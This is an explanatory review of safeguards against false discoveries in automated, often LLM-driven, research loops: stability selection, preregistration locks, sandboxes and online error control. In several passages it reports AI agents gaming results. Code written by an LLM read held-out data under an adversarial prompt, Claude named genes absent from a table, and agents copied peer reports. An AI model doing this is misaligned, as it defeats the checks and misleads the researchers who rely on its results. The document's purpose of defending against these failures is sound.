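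The last column is for independent predictors, each tested alone in a large sample. Even the tighter limit is far above those values, so a designer who relies on the limits will discard more real findings than necessary. On gene data from 62 colon tissue samples, Shah and Samworth allowed at most 0.5 expected selections of rarely chosen genes. The procedure selected about one gene on average under the original limit and about five under a version with a stronger assumption about the distribution's shape. The error in telling tumours from normal tissue fell from about 22% with the original limit to 16% with the second version. *Integrated path stability selection* (2024) has the same aim but uses each variable's selection shares across all penalty settings instead of only the highest share.

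The limit can also fail. *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017) set it to one false positive and counted the false positives in simulations. The lasso averaged 0.20, a method that selects variables in groups averaged 1.27, and a more elaborate one averaged 4.95. The failures were concentrated in certain types of data. One type averaged 12.95 false positives, while three others averaged fewer than 0.01. A system that replaces the lasso with a more complex search should therefore measure its false selections on shuffled data rather than rely on the formula.

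### Choosing π automatically

Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that results changed little for thresholds π between 0.6 and 0.9. *Data-Adaptive Automatic Threshold Calibration for Stability Selection* (Huang, Muller and Tarr, 2025) reports cases where the threshold matters a great deal. With 20 observations, 1,000 candidate variables and two real effects, the real variables often appeared in fewer than half of the runs, so any threshold in the usual range missed them.

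One method shuffles the pairing of outcomes and predictors, runs stability selection on the shuffled data, and uses the 95th percentile of the resulting selection shares as a noise floor. It then takes the variables whose shares in the original data exceed the floor and sets the selection threshold π at the point that best separates their shares into a high group and a low group. The extra run roughly doubles the computing time.

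When Huang and colleagues combined this with the formula above, false selections stayed within the limit in all 1,000 simulations of every setting. But the procedure was cautious. With 500 observations, 100 candidates, 20 real effects and a limit of two false selections, it found about eight of the real effects, even with the strongest signal they tried. In the 20-observation case it found almost nothing, because the formula requires π above 0.5 and a suitable value for those data was about 0.2.

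Bodinier, Filippi and colleagues (2021), in *Automated calibration for stability selection in penalised regression and graphical models*, choose the lasso penalty together with π, the share of runs that must select a variable for it to be kept. For each pair of values, they sort variables into those selected in nearly every run, those selected in almost none, and those in between. They choose the pair for which this sorting would be least likely if every variable had the same chance of selection. In one simulation with ten real effects, the method set π at 0.86 and kept eight of the ten real variables and one false one. Nouraie and Muller (2024), in *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications*, measure the stability of the whole selected set. They use this measure to choose the penalty, and they use the point at which it settles to decide how many subsamples are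 enough.

The proof of the limit assumes that π is fixed before anyone sees the data, so a π chosen from the same data needs separate justification. One safe approach is to fix the penalty settings and require π to be at least 0.6. Raising π can only remove variables, so the limit for 0.6 holds whatever value the algorithm picks. In the noise example, that limit is 2.5.

### Resampling a discovered equation

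Some discovery loops propose equations instead of lists of predictors. They use measurements of a system over time to estimate how fast each quantity changes. They then build a library of candidate terms, such as x₁, x₁x₂ and sin x₂, and look for a few that together reproduce those rates. The dominant method, SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), originally dropped terms whose coefficients fell below a cut-off set by hand, so two users could get different equations from the same data.

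*py-ARGOS* (Zhang and Carvalho, 2026) describes a Python package that uses resampling to decide which terms to keep in a model. The package first smooths the measurements, estimates their rates of change, and trims the library of candidate terms with two rounds of regression. It then draws bootstrap samples from the data with replacement, so some time points appear more than once and others not at all. It refits the lasso to each sample, uses the results to build a confidence interval for each coefficient, and keeps a term only if its interval excludes zero.

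This rule resembles stability selection with a high selection threshold π. If a 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the refitted coefficients, it excludes zero only when at least about 95% of the refits give the term a coefficient of the same sign.

Zhang and Carvalho tested the bootstrap on the Thomas system, a set of three equations with chaotic behaviour. They supplied a library of six terms plus a constant and drew 2,000 samples. The package kept exactly the two correct terms in each equation, with coefficients within 0.5% of the true values. The case was favourable because the noise was low and the short library contained every term needed.

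Their description of the selection as free of thresholds and independent of the analyst's choices is overstated, because the user still sets the interval level and supplies the library. Their example uses 90% intervals, whereas *Automatically identifying ordinary differential equations from data* (2023), which introduced the method, used 95%. The intervals also apply to one term at a time, while a library of all products up to the fifth degree in three variables has 56 terms per equation. Trimming removes most of these before the bootstrap, but the bootstrap doesn't repeat the trimming. The intervals therefore leave out part of the uncertainty from the search, as does a permutation test that shuffles only for the winning model.

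The package also offers a Bayesian version, which replaces the bootstrap with a probability distribution for each coefficient given the data. *Fast and principled equation discovery from chaos to climate* (2026) reports that this version used about a hundredth as much computation as the bootstrap. It needed less data than SINDy on all seven chaotic systems tested and tolerated more noise on six.

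Three diagnostics look for reasons to distrust an equation:

| Diagnostic | Problem it flags | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Variance inflation factor | Terms so similar that the data can hardly separate them | Above 10 |
| Pareto k | Single observations that strongly influence the fit | Above 0.7 |
| Residual check | A library that lacks a term the system needs | A visible pattern in the errors |

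The last two work only with the Bayesian version. All three run after the fit and only when called, so a loop that calls the package and extracts the equation gets no warning unless its designer has added those calls.

Requiring every model to pass the diagnostics could exclude correct ones. On the Rössler system, another chaotic benchmark, the Bayesian version recovered every term, with coefficients within 0.2% of the true values, but one term had a variance inflation factor of about 43. A cutoff of 10 would have rejected this correct equation. It might be better to respond to a high factor by rerunning the method with more data or a smaller library.

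### Varying the analysis

Unlike subsampling, a multiverse analysis keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis. The researcher lists the defensible choices at each step, runs every combination, and reports the full range of results. For the hippocampus study, three ways to adjust for head size, two ways to model age and four rules for excluding poor scans would give 24 analyses. If the difference between patients and healthy people appears in 23 of them, it doesn't depend much on those choices. If it appears in five, the researcher should report which five. CONFIRM uses a rule of this kind and requires at least 60% agreement.

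No formula like the one for stability selection converts that agreement into an error rate. The 24 analyses use the same people, so a chance pattern in the data can appear in all of them. The percentage also depends on which analyses the researcher includes, since adding ten minor variants of a favourable analysis will raise it.

Another way to explore the choices is to give many analysts the same data and question. In one such study, estimates from 164 teams of finance researchers varied by about as much as the standard error of a typical estimate. The study called this extra uncertainty "nonstandard error". *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) repeated the design with 150 Claude Code agents, giving them ten years of trading records for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Each agent worked alone on six questions about whether the market had changed, chose its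 own measures, and wrote a report. This stage typically cost about $3 per agent.

Each agent then received written reviews from two AI reviewers and could revise its work. Finally, it saw the five reports that the reviewers had rated highest and could revise again. In the table, the spread is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the agents' estimates, in percentage points per year:

| Question | Middle half of first estimates (% per year) | Spread at first | After reviews | After top reports |
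|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.74 to 1.70 | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted spread | −6.63 to −6.21 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realised spread | 2.33 to 7.61 | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
| Trading volume | −4.60 to 6.09 | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Volatility | 3.00 to 3.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Price impact | −13.23 to −2.89 | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

The agents disagreed about trading volume because they measured it in different units. Ninety measured it in dollars and found growth of about 6% a year, while the other 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 4.6%. Both answers are right, because the fund's price roughly doubled over the decade. Within each group, the agents agreed to within a quarter of a percentage point. Subsampling would probably not expose this problem, since both trends should reappear in most subsamples. Stating the question more precisely would fix it.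 The instructions defined the quoted spread as the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and all 150 agents found that it declined by a similar amount.

The choice of model also mattered. To measure market efficiency, all 50 agents running Opus 4.6 used variance ratios, while 87 of the 100 running Sonnet 4.6 used autocorrelations. A system that reruns a single model many times will therefore miss some reasonable analyses. Even two models may miss some, since all 150 agents fitted a straight-line trend, whereas 58% of the human teams in the earlier study worked with changes from one period to the next. The two studies used different data and mostly different questions, so this comparison is only rough.

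The reviews changed individual reports but not the overall spread. After reading them, 44% of the agents moved their estimates by more than half a percentage point, in no consistent direction. The top reports had a much larger effect, some of it plain imitation. On trading volume, 78 of the 90 agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. On price impact, four of the five top reports used the same measure, and 99% of the agents ended up using it. Their agreement is weak evidence that the measure is the best one. A loop that lets its agents read one another's work before counting how many agree will overstate how stable its result is.

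### Stable results that are wrong

A stability check can only catch errors whose effects vary across the subsamples or analyses it compares. The scanner confound in the two-hospital example will easily pass stability selection, because nearly every half-sample contains the same imbalance. A multiverse analysis will catch it only if some of the analyses adjust for the scanner. Fitting an equation with an incomplete library can likewise produce the same substitute term in nearly every bootstrap sample.

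Asking a language model the same question several times is an even weaker check, because neither the data nor the question changes. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave three models, all since superseded, a table of results from DESeq2, a standard program that tests which genes differ in activity between two groups of samples. The models had to pick out genes by rules such as an adjusted p-value between 0.05 and 0.10. Riasat ran each request ten times and compared the lists using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of genes on both lists by the number on at least one. The index ranges from 0 for lists with no genes in common to 1 for identical lists.

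The models gave nearly identical answers each time, but their agreement with DESeq2 varied widely:

| Task | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted p-value of 0.05 or less | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Adjusted p-value between 0.05 and 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Best 20 of 127 borderline genes | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The first row is the most relevant to false discoveries. No gene in the table met that threshold, so the correct answer was an empty list. A score of zero means Claude named genes anyway. In a separate ranking task, it returned 20 gene names per run that did not appear in the table.

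Some of the other evidence is weaker. Riasat used the models' least random setting, which largely guarantees that repeated answers will be nearly identical. In the third task, Riasat asked the models to weigh both effect size and p-value, but ranked the genes in the reference list by p-value alone. GPT-5.2's score of 0.14 (five shared genes out of 20) may partly reflect that mismatch. Riasat also reports that small changes in wording altered the answers, but one of the two prompts called for ranking mainly by effect size, so a different list was the right response. The study covers a single dataset.

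The first two tasks need no judgement, since one line of ordinary code can filter a table by p-value and give the correct list every time, and another can reject any gene name missing from the table. Where a loop has an exact reference like this, checking the answer against it takes less compute than asking the model ten times and catches the errors that repetition misses.

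## Fixing the pass thresholds before the results are seen

A validation test gives little protection if the system, or the person running it, can choose the threshold after seeing the result. A result of p = 0.03 passes at a threshold of 0.05 but fails at 0.01, and someone who has already seen it can argue for either threshold. The CriticAL researchers chose their threshold after inspecting the p-values. A pre-committed threshold is one that the designers fix, and protect from change, before they see the results.

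Fixing the number is not enough, because a loop that cannot move the pass mark may still be able to move the score.

### What a plan must fix

For the hippocampus study, a binding plan would cover at least eight items:

| Item | A fixed choice | What a loop could do if the item stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The hippocampus is smaller in patients with dementia | Count a difference in either direction as a success |
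| Outcome | Total volume of both sides, adjusted for head size | Report the left side if only that passes |
| Data split | Search in one collection of scans, test in another | Redraw the split until the test half agrees |
| Exclusions | Drop scans with a motion score above 3 | Drop the scans that weaken the result |
| Test | Permutation test within each hospital, 9,999 shuffles | Switch to a test that gives a smaller p-value |
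| Pass mark | p of 0.01 or less | Relax the mark until the result passes |
| Attempts | One analysis, with a rerun only after a crash | Revise and retest until something passes |
| Stopping rule | Test once, after scanning 200 people | Stop collecting data at a favourable moment |

Suppose a plan sets the pass mark at 0.05 and fixes everything except the stopping rule. The loop tests after 40, 80, 120, 160 and 200 people and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05. If dementia makes no difference to volume, a single test at 200 people will pass 5% of the time. Testing five times raises this to about 14%, and ten times to about 19%. If the loop stops at 120 people, its report will look the same as one from a study planned from the start to scan 120.

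*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists additional choices researchers face when they run behavioural experiments on LLMs, including the exact model version, the full wording of the prompt, the settings that control randomness, the number of retries, and how to handle refused or garbled answers. If another LLM scores the answers, its version and prompt are also choices.

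Vaccaro uses anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand, to illustrate the problem. A simulation ran 2,430 versions of an anchoring experiment on LLMs, varying factors such as the model family, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. A researcher could pick three models that happened to agree and present them as a robustness check. Vaccaro proposes listing every planned variant in advance and reporting all of them, including those with unfavourable results.

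### Locking the plan

Code can end up differing from the prose plan it is supposed to follow. If the plan is a machine-readable file, the program can read the pass mark, the exclusions and the number of attempts directly from it. CONFIRM also freezes its plan before it tests a claim.

A cryptographic hash makes changes to such a file detectable. It is a short string computed from the file's contents, and altering a single character of the file produces a completely different string. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. The program can recompute the hash each time it starts and stop if it differs from the stored value. An outside timestamp, such as an entry in a public registry, adds evidence of when the plan existed.

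*SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) used most of these devices. It is a benchmark in which an AI agent has one simulated year to find a profitable way to run a greenhouse. The study compared three low-cost language models with a conventional optimisation program on 48 simulated sites. Before the main run, the researchers fixed the sample size, statistical tests, models, prompts and code. The run would not start unless 167 files matched their locked hashes and the prompts, model identities and computing environment also matched. They locked the analysis code later, while the experiments were running but before any score existed.

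The researchers also had to protect the choice of test sites, which depended on a random seed, the number that starts a random-number generator. They kept the seed secret so that developers could not tune their agents to those sites. To prevent themselves from trying several seeds and keeping a favourable one, they published a salted hash, computed from the seed and some random text. The random text stops outsiders from finding the seed by hashing every likely number. If the researchers release the seed, anyone will be able to check it against the hash, but for now they are keeping it secret so that the sites remain useful for testing future agents.

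Before checking the simulator against the recorded climate of real greenhouses, the researchers set limits on how far it could depart from those records. They ran the check once. The temperature error was 2.58 °C against a limit of 2.04 °C, and the humidity error was 10.0 percentage points against a limit of 8.5. Only the carbon dioxide error was within its limit. Ding and Feng reported the failure and warned that SlowLab's numbers do not predict what a real greenhouse would do. Without a limit set beforehand, it would have been easy to call a temperature error of 2.6 °C acceptable.

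Locks preserve mistakes too. After the first part of the run, the researchers found that the optimiser was receiving its inputs in alphabetical order, although they had trained its statistical model on a different order. They corrected the error under a new lock, reran every affected experiment with the same sites and prompts, and applied the locked analysis code once to the new data. The corrected optimiser did much better, which widened its lead over the language models:

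| Language model | Original gap (euros per m²) | p | Corrected gap (euros per m²) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −3.09 | below 0.001 | −5.60 | below 0.001 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | −2.05 | 0.044 | −4.71 | below 0.001 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −1.43 | 0.29 | −3.99 | below 0.001 |

The researchers made this change after seeing results, which a lock is meant to prevent. The fault was clear, however, and they had few choices in how to repair it. People may still search harder for bugs when a result disappoints them, and a lock can't prevent that. Ding and Feng published both sets of results, so readers can see that the finding for GLM depends on the correction.

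Freezing a plan also has a drawback. The researchers had allowed three settings for how widely the optimiser searched around its best result so far. The widest setting performed best, which suggests that a wider one might have done better still, but they could not try it under the frozen rule.

### What a hash does not prove

A matching hash shows that a file is identical to the one somebody hashed, but not when they hashed it. If the hash is stored in a private repository, the owner controls the only record. Git, the standard tool for storing successive versions of code, lets users set the date on an entry and change earlier entries. Someone could run the analysis, choose a pass mark that the result meets, write a plan that specifies it and backdate the hash.

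A private hash also does not show how many other plans a team made. A team could lock twenty plans with different outcomes and reveal only the one that succeeded. An outside timestamp establishes a plan's date but does not prevent this, since the team can timestamp all twenty. Public registries help. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* notes that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate submissions, and that the Open Science Framework makes every registered plan public after a set period.

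SlowLab's lock left out one important item, the preregistration documents. Ding and Feng later recorded hashes of the version they had uploaded before the run. How much this proves to an outsider depends on whether the host's records confirm the upload date.

### Fixed gates in an autonomous search

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, describes a loop that searched under fixed gates. scGPT is a neural network trained on the gene activity of individual cells. The loop looked for places inside the network where the numbers representing cells form a biologically meaningful arrangement, for example by stage of development. One AI agent proposed and tested ideas, and another reviewed them and rejected any that failed a gate. There were three gates:

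- **Trustworthiness of at least 0.80.** This score measures how well cells that are close neighbours in the original data remain neighbours after compression to a few dimensions.
- **A correlation of at least 0.20 on held-out data.** The arrangement had to predict known biological distances between cell types in three tests, which held out random samples, whole donors and whole branches of the cell family tree.
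- **A permutation p-value of 0.001 or less.** The test shuffled the data within donors and tissues, so differences between people or organs could not produce a pass.

The loop rejected dozens of ideas because their effects were weak or did not hold up on held-out data. The first to pass every gate was H65, an arrangement that follows the development of blood cells, with a permutation p-value of 0.0005. If each idea is tested only once, the p-value gate was strict enough for a search of this size, because fifty ideas with no real effect would have only about a 5% chance of producing even one pass.

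Kendiukhov then took over from the loop and applied the same gates to other collections of cells:

| Data | Trustworthiness | Random samples | New donors | New branches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cells | 0.979 | 0.495 | 0.496 | 0.382 | Pass |
| Lung cells | 0.617 | 0.236 | 0.687 | 0.058 | Fail |
| Cells from 27 tissues | 0.985 | 0.594 | 0.596 | 0.453 | Pass |

The lung data had the highest correlation in the table, 0.687, but still failed because the rule required every score to pass. Someone who chose the measure after seeing the results could have reported that correlation as a successful replication.

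The loop also ran a paired null branch, H66, which applied the same procedure to a different biological target. H66 was a negative control, a case that should be rejected. If it had passed, the procedure might have been producing the pattern regardless of the target. It failed, and Kendiukhov concludes that the signal reflects blood-cell development rather than a by-product of the method.

One control is weak evidence for that. A procedure that wrongly accepted half of all null branches would still reject a single null branch half the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of wrong acceptance is below 5%, a loop would have to test at least 59 null branches and pass none. The paper does not give H66's scores, so it is unclear how narrowly the branch failed.

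Another idea, H38, which concerned how cells signal to one another, shows what happens when the number of attempts is not fixed. H38 passed its gates on the original data but failed on new data because it scored 0.074 lower on the correlation scale than a simple standard compression method. Randomly chosen gene pairs also matched the real ones about 37% of the time. Kendiukhov then reworked the method repeatedly and scored each version on the new data. Across the six versions reported, the margin over the simple method was −0.091, −0.020, −0.006, +0.003, −0.002 and finally +0.006.

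The paper counts the last version as a pass. No version trained on the new data, but results on those data influenced the decision to stop, so they were no longer an independent test. The final margin is also smaller than the change from the previous version. Under a plan that allowed one external attempt, H38 would have counted as a failure, and any later version would have needed another set of cells.

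Kendiukhov calls the gates "pre-registered", but the account of the methods includes no registry or hash, so readers have to take the author's word that the thresholds were set before the results were seen.

### Keeping held-out data out of reach

A plan that reserves held-out data must also keep the search from using them. DiscoPER, the system in Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha's *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026), explores a dataset without being given a question. It writes each hypothesis as a program that runs a statistical test. It may revise that program without limit on the training data, but may then run it only once on a held-out validation set.

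To pass, a hypothesis needs an effect size of at least 0.2 and a p-value of 0.05 or less on both the training and validation data. The validation effect must also be at least 60% as large as the training effect, so if the training effect is 0.5, the validation effect must be at least 0.3. This condition excludes programs that fit the training data too closely.

On 800 wildlife observations, DiscoPER recovered eight of nine patterns that ecologists had already published, and 72.7% of its hypotheses passed. The LLM might have remembered the published patterns, so Zhao and colleagues reversed five of them in an altered dataset. For instance, they moved most of the fungi records from autumn to spring. DiscoPER still proposed many hypotheses based on what the LLM already knew, but those that passed followed the altered data, so the gate was testing claims against the data. The pass rate is less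 informative because, as the researchers acknowledge, a system can raise it by proposing obvious hypotheses.

Testing each program only once on the validation set stops DiscoPER from tuning a program to that set, but it does not limit how many programs are tested. If 100 false hypotheses passed the training stage, up to about five would reach p = 0.05 on the validation data by chance. The minimum effect size would exclude most of these in a large dataset but not in a small one. DiscoPER also uses its lists of accepted and rejected claims to guide later proposals. This leaks information about the validation set into the search, so the set gradually becomes a less reliable test with repeated use.

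Sargsyan avoids this by assigning each hypothesis in the wine study its own held-out cases before any testing began. The LLM therefore can't use the result of one test to learn about the cases that will be used to test its next hypothesis. But each hypothesis gets fewer cases as the number of hypotheses grows. A thousand held-out cases provide 200 each for five hypotheses, but only ten each for a hundred.

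The fixed program that judges each change, called a harness, also controls access to the data. The main system generates it before the LLM writes any code, and the LLM fills in only a few functions, such as the one that improves the classifier. The harness passes that function only the exploration data and loads the reserved cases once the classifier is final.

The harness controls what the function receives, but code written by an LLM can normally open any file on the computer. Sargsyan therefore built a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the validation file does not exist. Any program the code launches is restricted in the same way. Under an adversarial prompt, the leak rate was 1.00 when the model was only told to leave the held-out data alone and 0.00 when the code ran in the sandbox.

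Sargsyan's main system does not yet use the sandbox, which exists only as a separate component. The sandbox also cannot hide public data, because standard software libraries include many well-known datasets that an LLM's code could load. The LLM still writes the baseline that the harness compares each improvement with. A deliberately poor baseline would make almost any change look significant, so a plan for this kind of study also has to fix the comparison in advance.

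### When an analysis can be rerun at once

Preregistration means publicly committing to a hypothesis and an analysis before collecting the data. It has long been required for clinical trials, and psychologists adopted it after many published findings failed to replicate. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Vaccaro takes this as a sign that preregistration reduces selective reporting.

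Preregistration works because the data do not exist when the researcher commits to the plan. That condition fails when a loop analyses an existing dataset, or when an LLM produces the data on demand. A researcher can run the analysis in a minute, adjust it until it succeeds, register the successful version, then run it again and present that as the first run. The timestamp will be genuine, and the registered plan will match the published analysis exactly.

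The economist John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need it more, because cost used to limit how many versions a researcher could try. This is a good argument for some restraint, but researchers could still search privately and register afterwards. Vaccaro's template therefore also has researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and confirm that data collection has not begun. Both measures rely on researchers' honesty, although lying on record is riskier for them than saying nothing. An automated loop could do better by logging every run, provided that nobody can run the analysis outside the logged system.

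*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* restores the missing condition by using a model that does not yet exist. It applies to studies in which an LLM labels or generates the data, and it has four steps:

1. Develop the procedure freely on current models.
2. Register the complete procedure, together with a rule stating which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
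4. Run the registered analysis on that model and report the result.

The eligibility rule must be precise enough for a stranger to apply. It can set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, and it should cover what happens if a company launches a new family of models. The plan also defines a valid answer and sets how many times to retry an invalid one and when to abandon a model for the next. Otherwise, a researcher who disliked the first result could declare that model unsuitable.

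The researchers tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, an LLM judged whether each of 100 peer reviews was written by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the correct share was zero. In the other, the LLM judged which day had fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. The second day had fewer in about half of the pairs. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on up to 20 models from four companies. They counted a false effect when an LLM labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

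Whenever a combination produced a false effect, they checked whether it did so again on the next model released. The false effect disappeared in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (74%) and in 32 of 44 for the diaries (73%). They also followed their own advice and registered the experiment on AsPredicted on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven combinations had produced a false effect on the previous model, and only one did so on Grok 4.20.

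Some of these effects were probably noise. A fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 tosses about 31% of the time. Across all models, 44 of the 184 usable diary results (24%) reached 53%. After a false effect, the next model produced another in 27% of cases, which is barely more. So searching for a favourable prompt gained the researcher almost nothing on the next model, which is the protocol's purpose. But the experiment provides little evidence about stronger manipulation. The researchers note that a conventional one-sided test would require 59%, and only two of the 184 results reached it.

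The protocol held up reasonably well against a researcher who tried to beat it. A researcher who registered the combination with the largest false effect, or the one that had worked most often on earlier models, still failed at least 60% of the time. With models from a single company, the failure rate was at least 50%, based on small numbers. The protocol could still detect real effects. When the researchers resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower, the next model detected the difference about as often as a repeat run on the same model. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

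Waiting for a newer model without registering would not have worked, because four of the six models released after the registration still produced a false effect under at least one combination. A researcher who switched to one of those models could have searched again and found a false effect.

A new model also does not protect against an error that all models share. If a leading prompt pushes every LLM towards the same answer, the false effect will appear in each new model. The method does not help when a loop uses an LLM only to write ordinary statistical code, because a regression on a fixed dataset gives the same p-value whichever model wrote the program. In that case, the commitment has to come before new data, such as the next wave of a health survey or laboratory measurements not yet made.

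## Controlling errors across hundreds of tests

If a loop tests 2,000 worthless candidates at a fixed threshold of 0.05, it will report about 100 of them as valid. The threshold therefore has to become stricter as the tests accumulate.

### Corrections for a finished list

The Bonferroni correction divides the pass mark by the number of tests. For the 200 noise predictors, the mark becomes 0.05/200 = 0.00025. Each predictor has a 0.00025 chance of passing, and 200 such chances add up to 0.05. The probability of even one false positive is therefore at most 5%, whether or not the tests are related to one another. But many real effects also fail such a strict test.

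The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows some false findings but limits their expected share of the accepted candidates, known as the false discovery rate (FDR). It sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with a threshold of α × i/N, where α is the target FDR. It accepts every candidate up to and including the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. For example, if ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.030, 0.041, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90, and α is 0.05, the thresholds start at 0.005 and rise in steps of 0.005. The fourth p-value is the last to fall within its threshold (0.019 against 0.020), so four candidates pass. Bonferroni would accept two, and an uncorrected cut-off of 0.05 would accept six.

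The procedure works because a cut-off of s produces at most N × s false positives on average. Dividing N × s by the number of candidates that pass estimates the share of them that are false positives, and the procedure uses the largest cut-off that keeps this estimate at or below α. In the example, a cut-off of 0.020 gives 0.2 expected false positives among the four candidates that pass, or 5%.

This guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. To cover every kind of dependence, a designer must divide α by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, which is about 5.9 for 200 tests.

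### Why a loop needs an online method

Both corrections assume that testing has finished. A discovery loop usually has to evaluate each candidate before then, because the result shapes the next proposal and the total number of proposals isn't known in advance.

Rerunning Benjamini–Hochberg after every test does not solve the problem, because later results can reverse earlier acceptances. Suppose the loop in the example runs ten more tests and all give large p-values. N is now 20, so the first four marks fall to 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.010. Only two of the four accepted findings still pass, and the loop may already have built new candidates on the other two. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) reviews methods that avoid such reversals. An online method decides on each hypothesis from the results so far, without knowing how many tests are still to come.

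The simplest online method divides 0.05 in advance among an endless series of tests. For example, it could start with a threshold of 0.025 and halve it for each new test. The chance of any false positive stays below 5%, but the threshold for the tenth test is 0.00005, and after twenty tests almost no result could pass.

Some working systems restart the correction for each new hypothesis. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes a system that refines a hypothesis over several steps and applies Bonferroni only to those steps. If it did this for 20 hypotheses with a cut-off of 0.05, and none of the effects existed, the chance of at least one false finding could still reach 64%.

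### An error budget with refunds

LORD ("levels based on recent discovery") lets a loop keep testing without its thresholds always shrinking towards zero. Javanmard and Montanari (2016), in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*, built it on alpha-investing, an earlier idea that treats the permitted error as a budget.

When a loop tests a true null hypothesis at a threshold of 0.001, it has at most a 0.001 chance of a false positive. The thresholds used so far therefore add up to at least the expected number of false positives. To keep false findings to a share α of all discoveries, the loop can keep

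sum of thresholds so far ≤ α × (number of discoveries, or 1 if there are none).

Each discovery after the first raises this limit by α, which is why the budget can include refunds. An FDR of 5% allows five false discoveries in a loop that makes 100.

LORD starts with a budget W₀, which is smaller than α, and adds α − W₀ after each discovery. A fixed list of fractions γ(1), γ(2), γ(3) and so on, which together add up to 1, determines how quickly the loop spends each amount. The threshold for test t is

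αₜ = W₀·γ(t) + (α − W₀)·Σ γ(t − s),

where the sum runs over every earlier test s that produced a discovery. Because the fractions add up to 1, the loop can never spend more than the whole of W₀ or the whole of any refund. After R discoveries it has spent at most W₀ + R(α − W₀), which always stays within the limit above.

Sargsyan illustrates the rule with made-up p-values for five proposed changes to the wine classifier. The target α is 0.05 and W₀ is 0.005, so each discovery adds 0.045. The first five fractions are 0.05352, 0.01164, 0.00991, 0.00824 and 0.00699.

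| Test | Proposed change | p-value | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Radial basis function kernel | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Discovery |
| 2 | Rescaling the features | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | Not significant |
| 3 | Tuning the regularisation | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Discovery |
| 4 | Polynomial kernel | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | Not significant |
| 5 | Selecting a subset of features | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | Not significant |

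The threshold for test 1 is 0.005 × 0.05352 = 0.00027. The kernel passes, and the refund raises the threshold for test 2 about ninefold, to 0.005 × 0.01164 + 0.045 × 0.05352 = 0.00247. Rescaling would have passed at 0.05 but fails at this threshold, so the threshold for test 3 drops to 0.00057. Regularisation still passes, and its refund raises the next threshold.

### Accounting that the loop cannot skip

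A correct formula controls errors only if the loop applies it. Robertson and colleagues used the free R package onlineFDR, which computes thresholds for LORD and many related methods. As Sargsyan points out, nothing in such a package stops a program from ignoring the threshold or omitting a test from the record.

Sargsyan's software, written in the programming language Haskell, gives the loop a single function for testing a hypothesis. Each time the loop calls it, the function

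1. looks up the current state, which includes the budget, the test number and the times of past discoveries;
2. runs the experiment and collects the p-value;
3. computes the threshold from the state and decides whether the candidate passes;
4. updates the state; and
5. checks that the test number has risen by exactly one, and halts with an error if it has not.

The loop cannot get a verdict without updating the budget, because one step does both and the compiler rejects code that separates them. The LLM never handles the threshold.

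The mathematical guarantee rests on four conditions, which the software secures in different ways:

| Condition | How the software meets it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The p-values are valid when there is no effect | A fixed permutation test on held-out cases | Assumed, with support from simulations |
| Each threshold depends only on past results | The threshold function receives only the stored state | Enforced by the program's structure |
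| Each null p-value is independent of past decisions | Separate held-out cases for each hypothesis | Enforced by the harness, with the sandbox not yet connected |
| Spending stays within the budget | The LORD formula and checked arithmetic | Proved |

Sargsyan used Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to prove that LORD controls the marginal FDR, the average number of false discoveries divided by the average number of all discoveries. The ordinary FDR is the share of discoveries that are false in each run, averaged across runs. The two can differ greatly. Suppose half of all runs report one discovery, which is false, and the other half report 99 true ones. The marginal FDR is 0.5/50, or 1%, while the FDR is 50%.

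For the ordinary FDR, the Lean proof covers only thresholds that do not depend on earlier discoveries. LORD's thresholds do, so its FDR guarantee relies on Javanmard and Montanari's pen-and-paper proof. Both proofs apply only when the number of tests is fixed in advance, so they do not cover a loop that stops when its results look good. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) covers this case with a variant of LORD called SupLORD.

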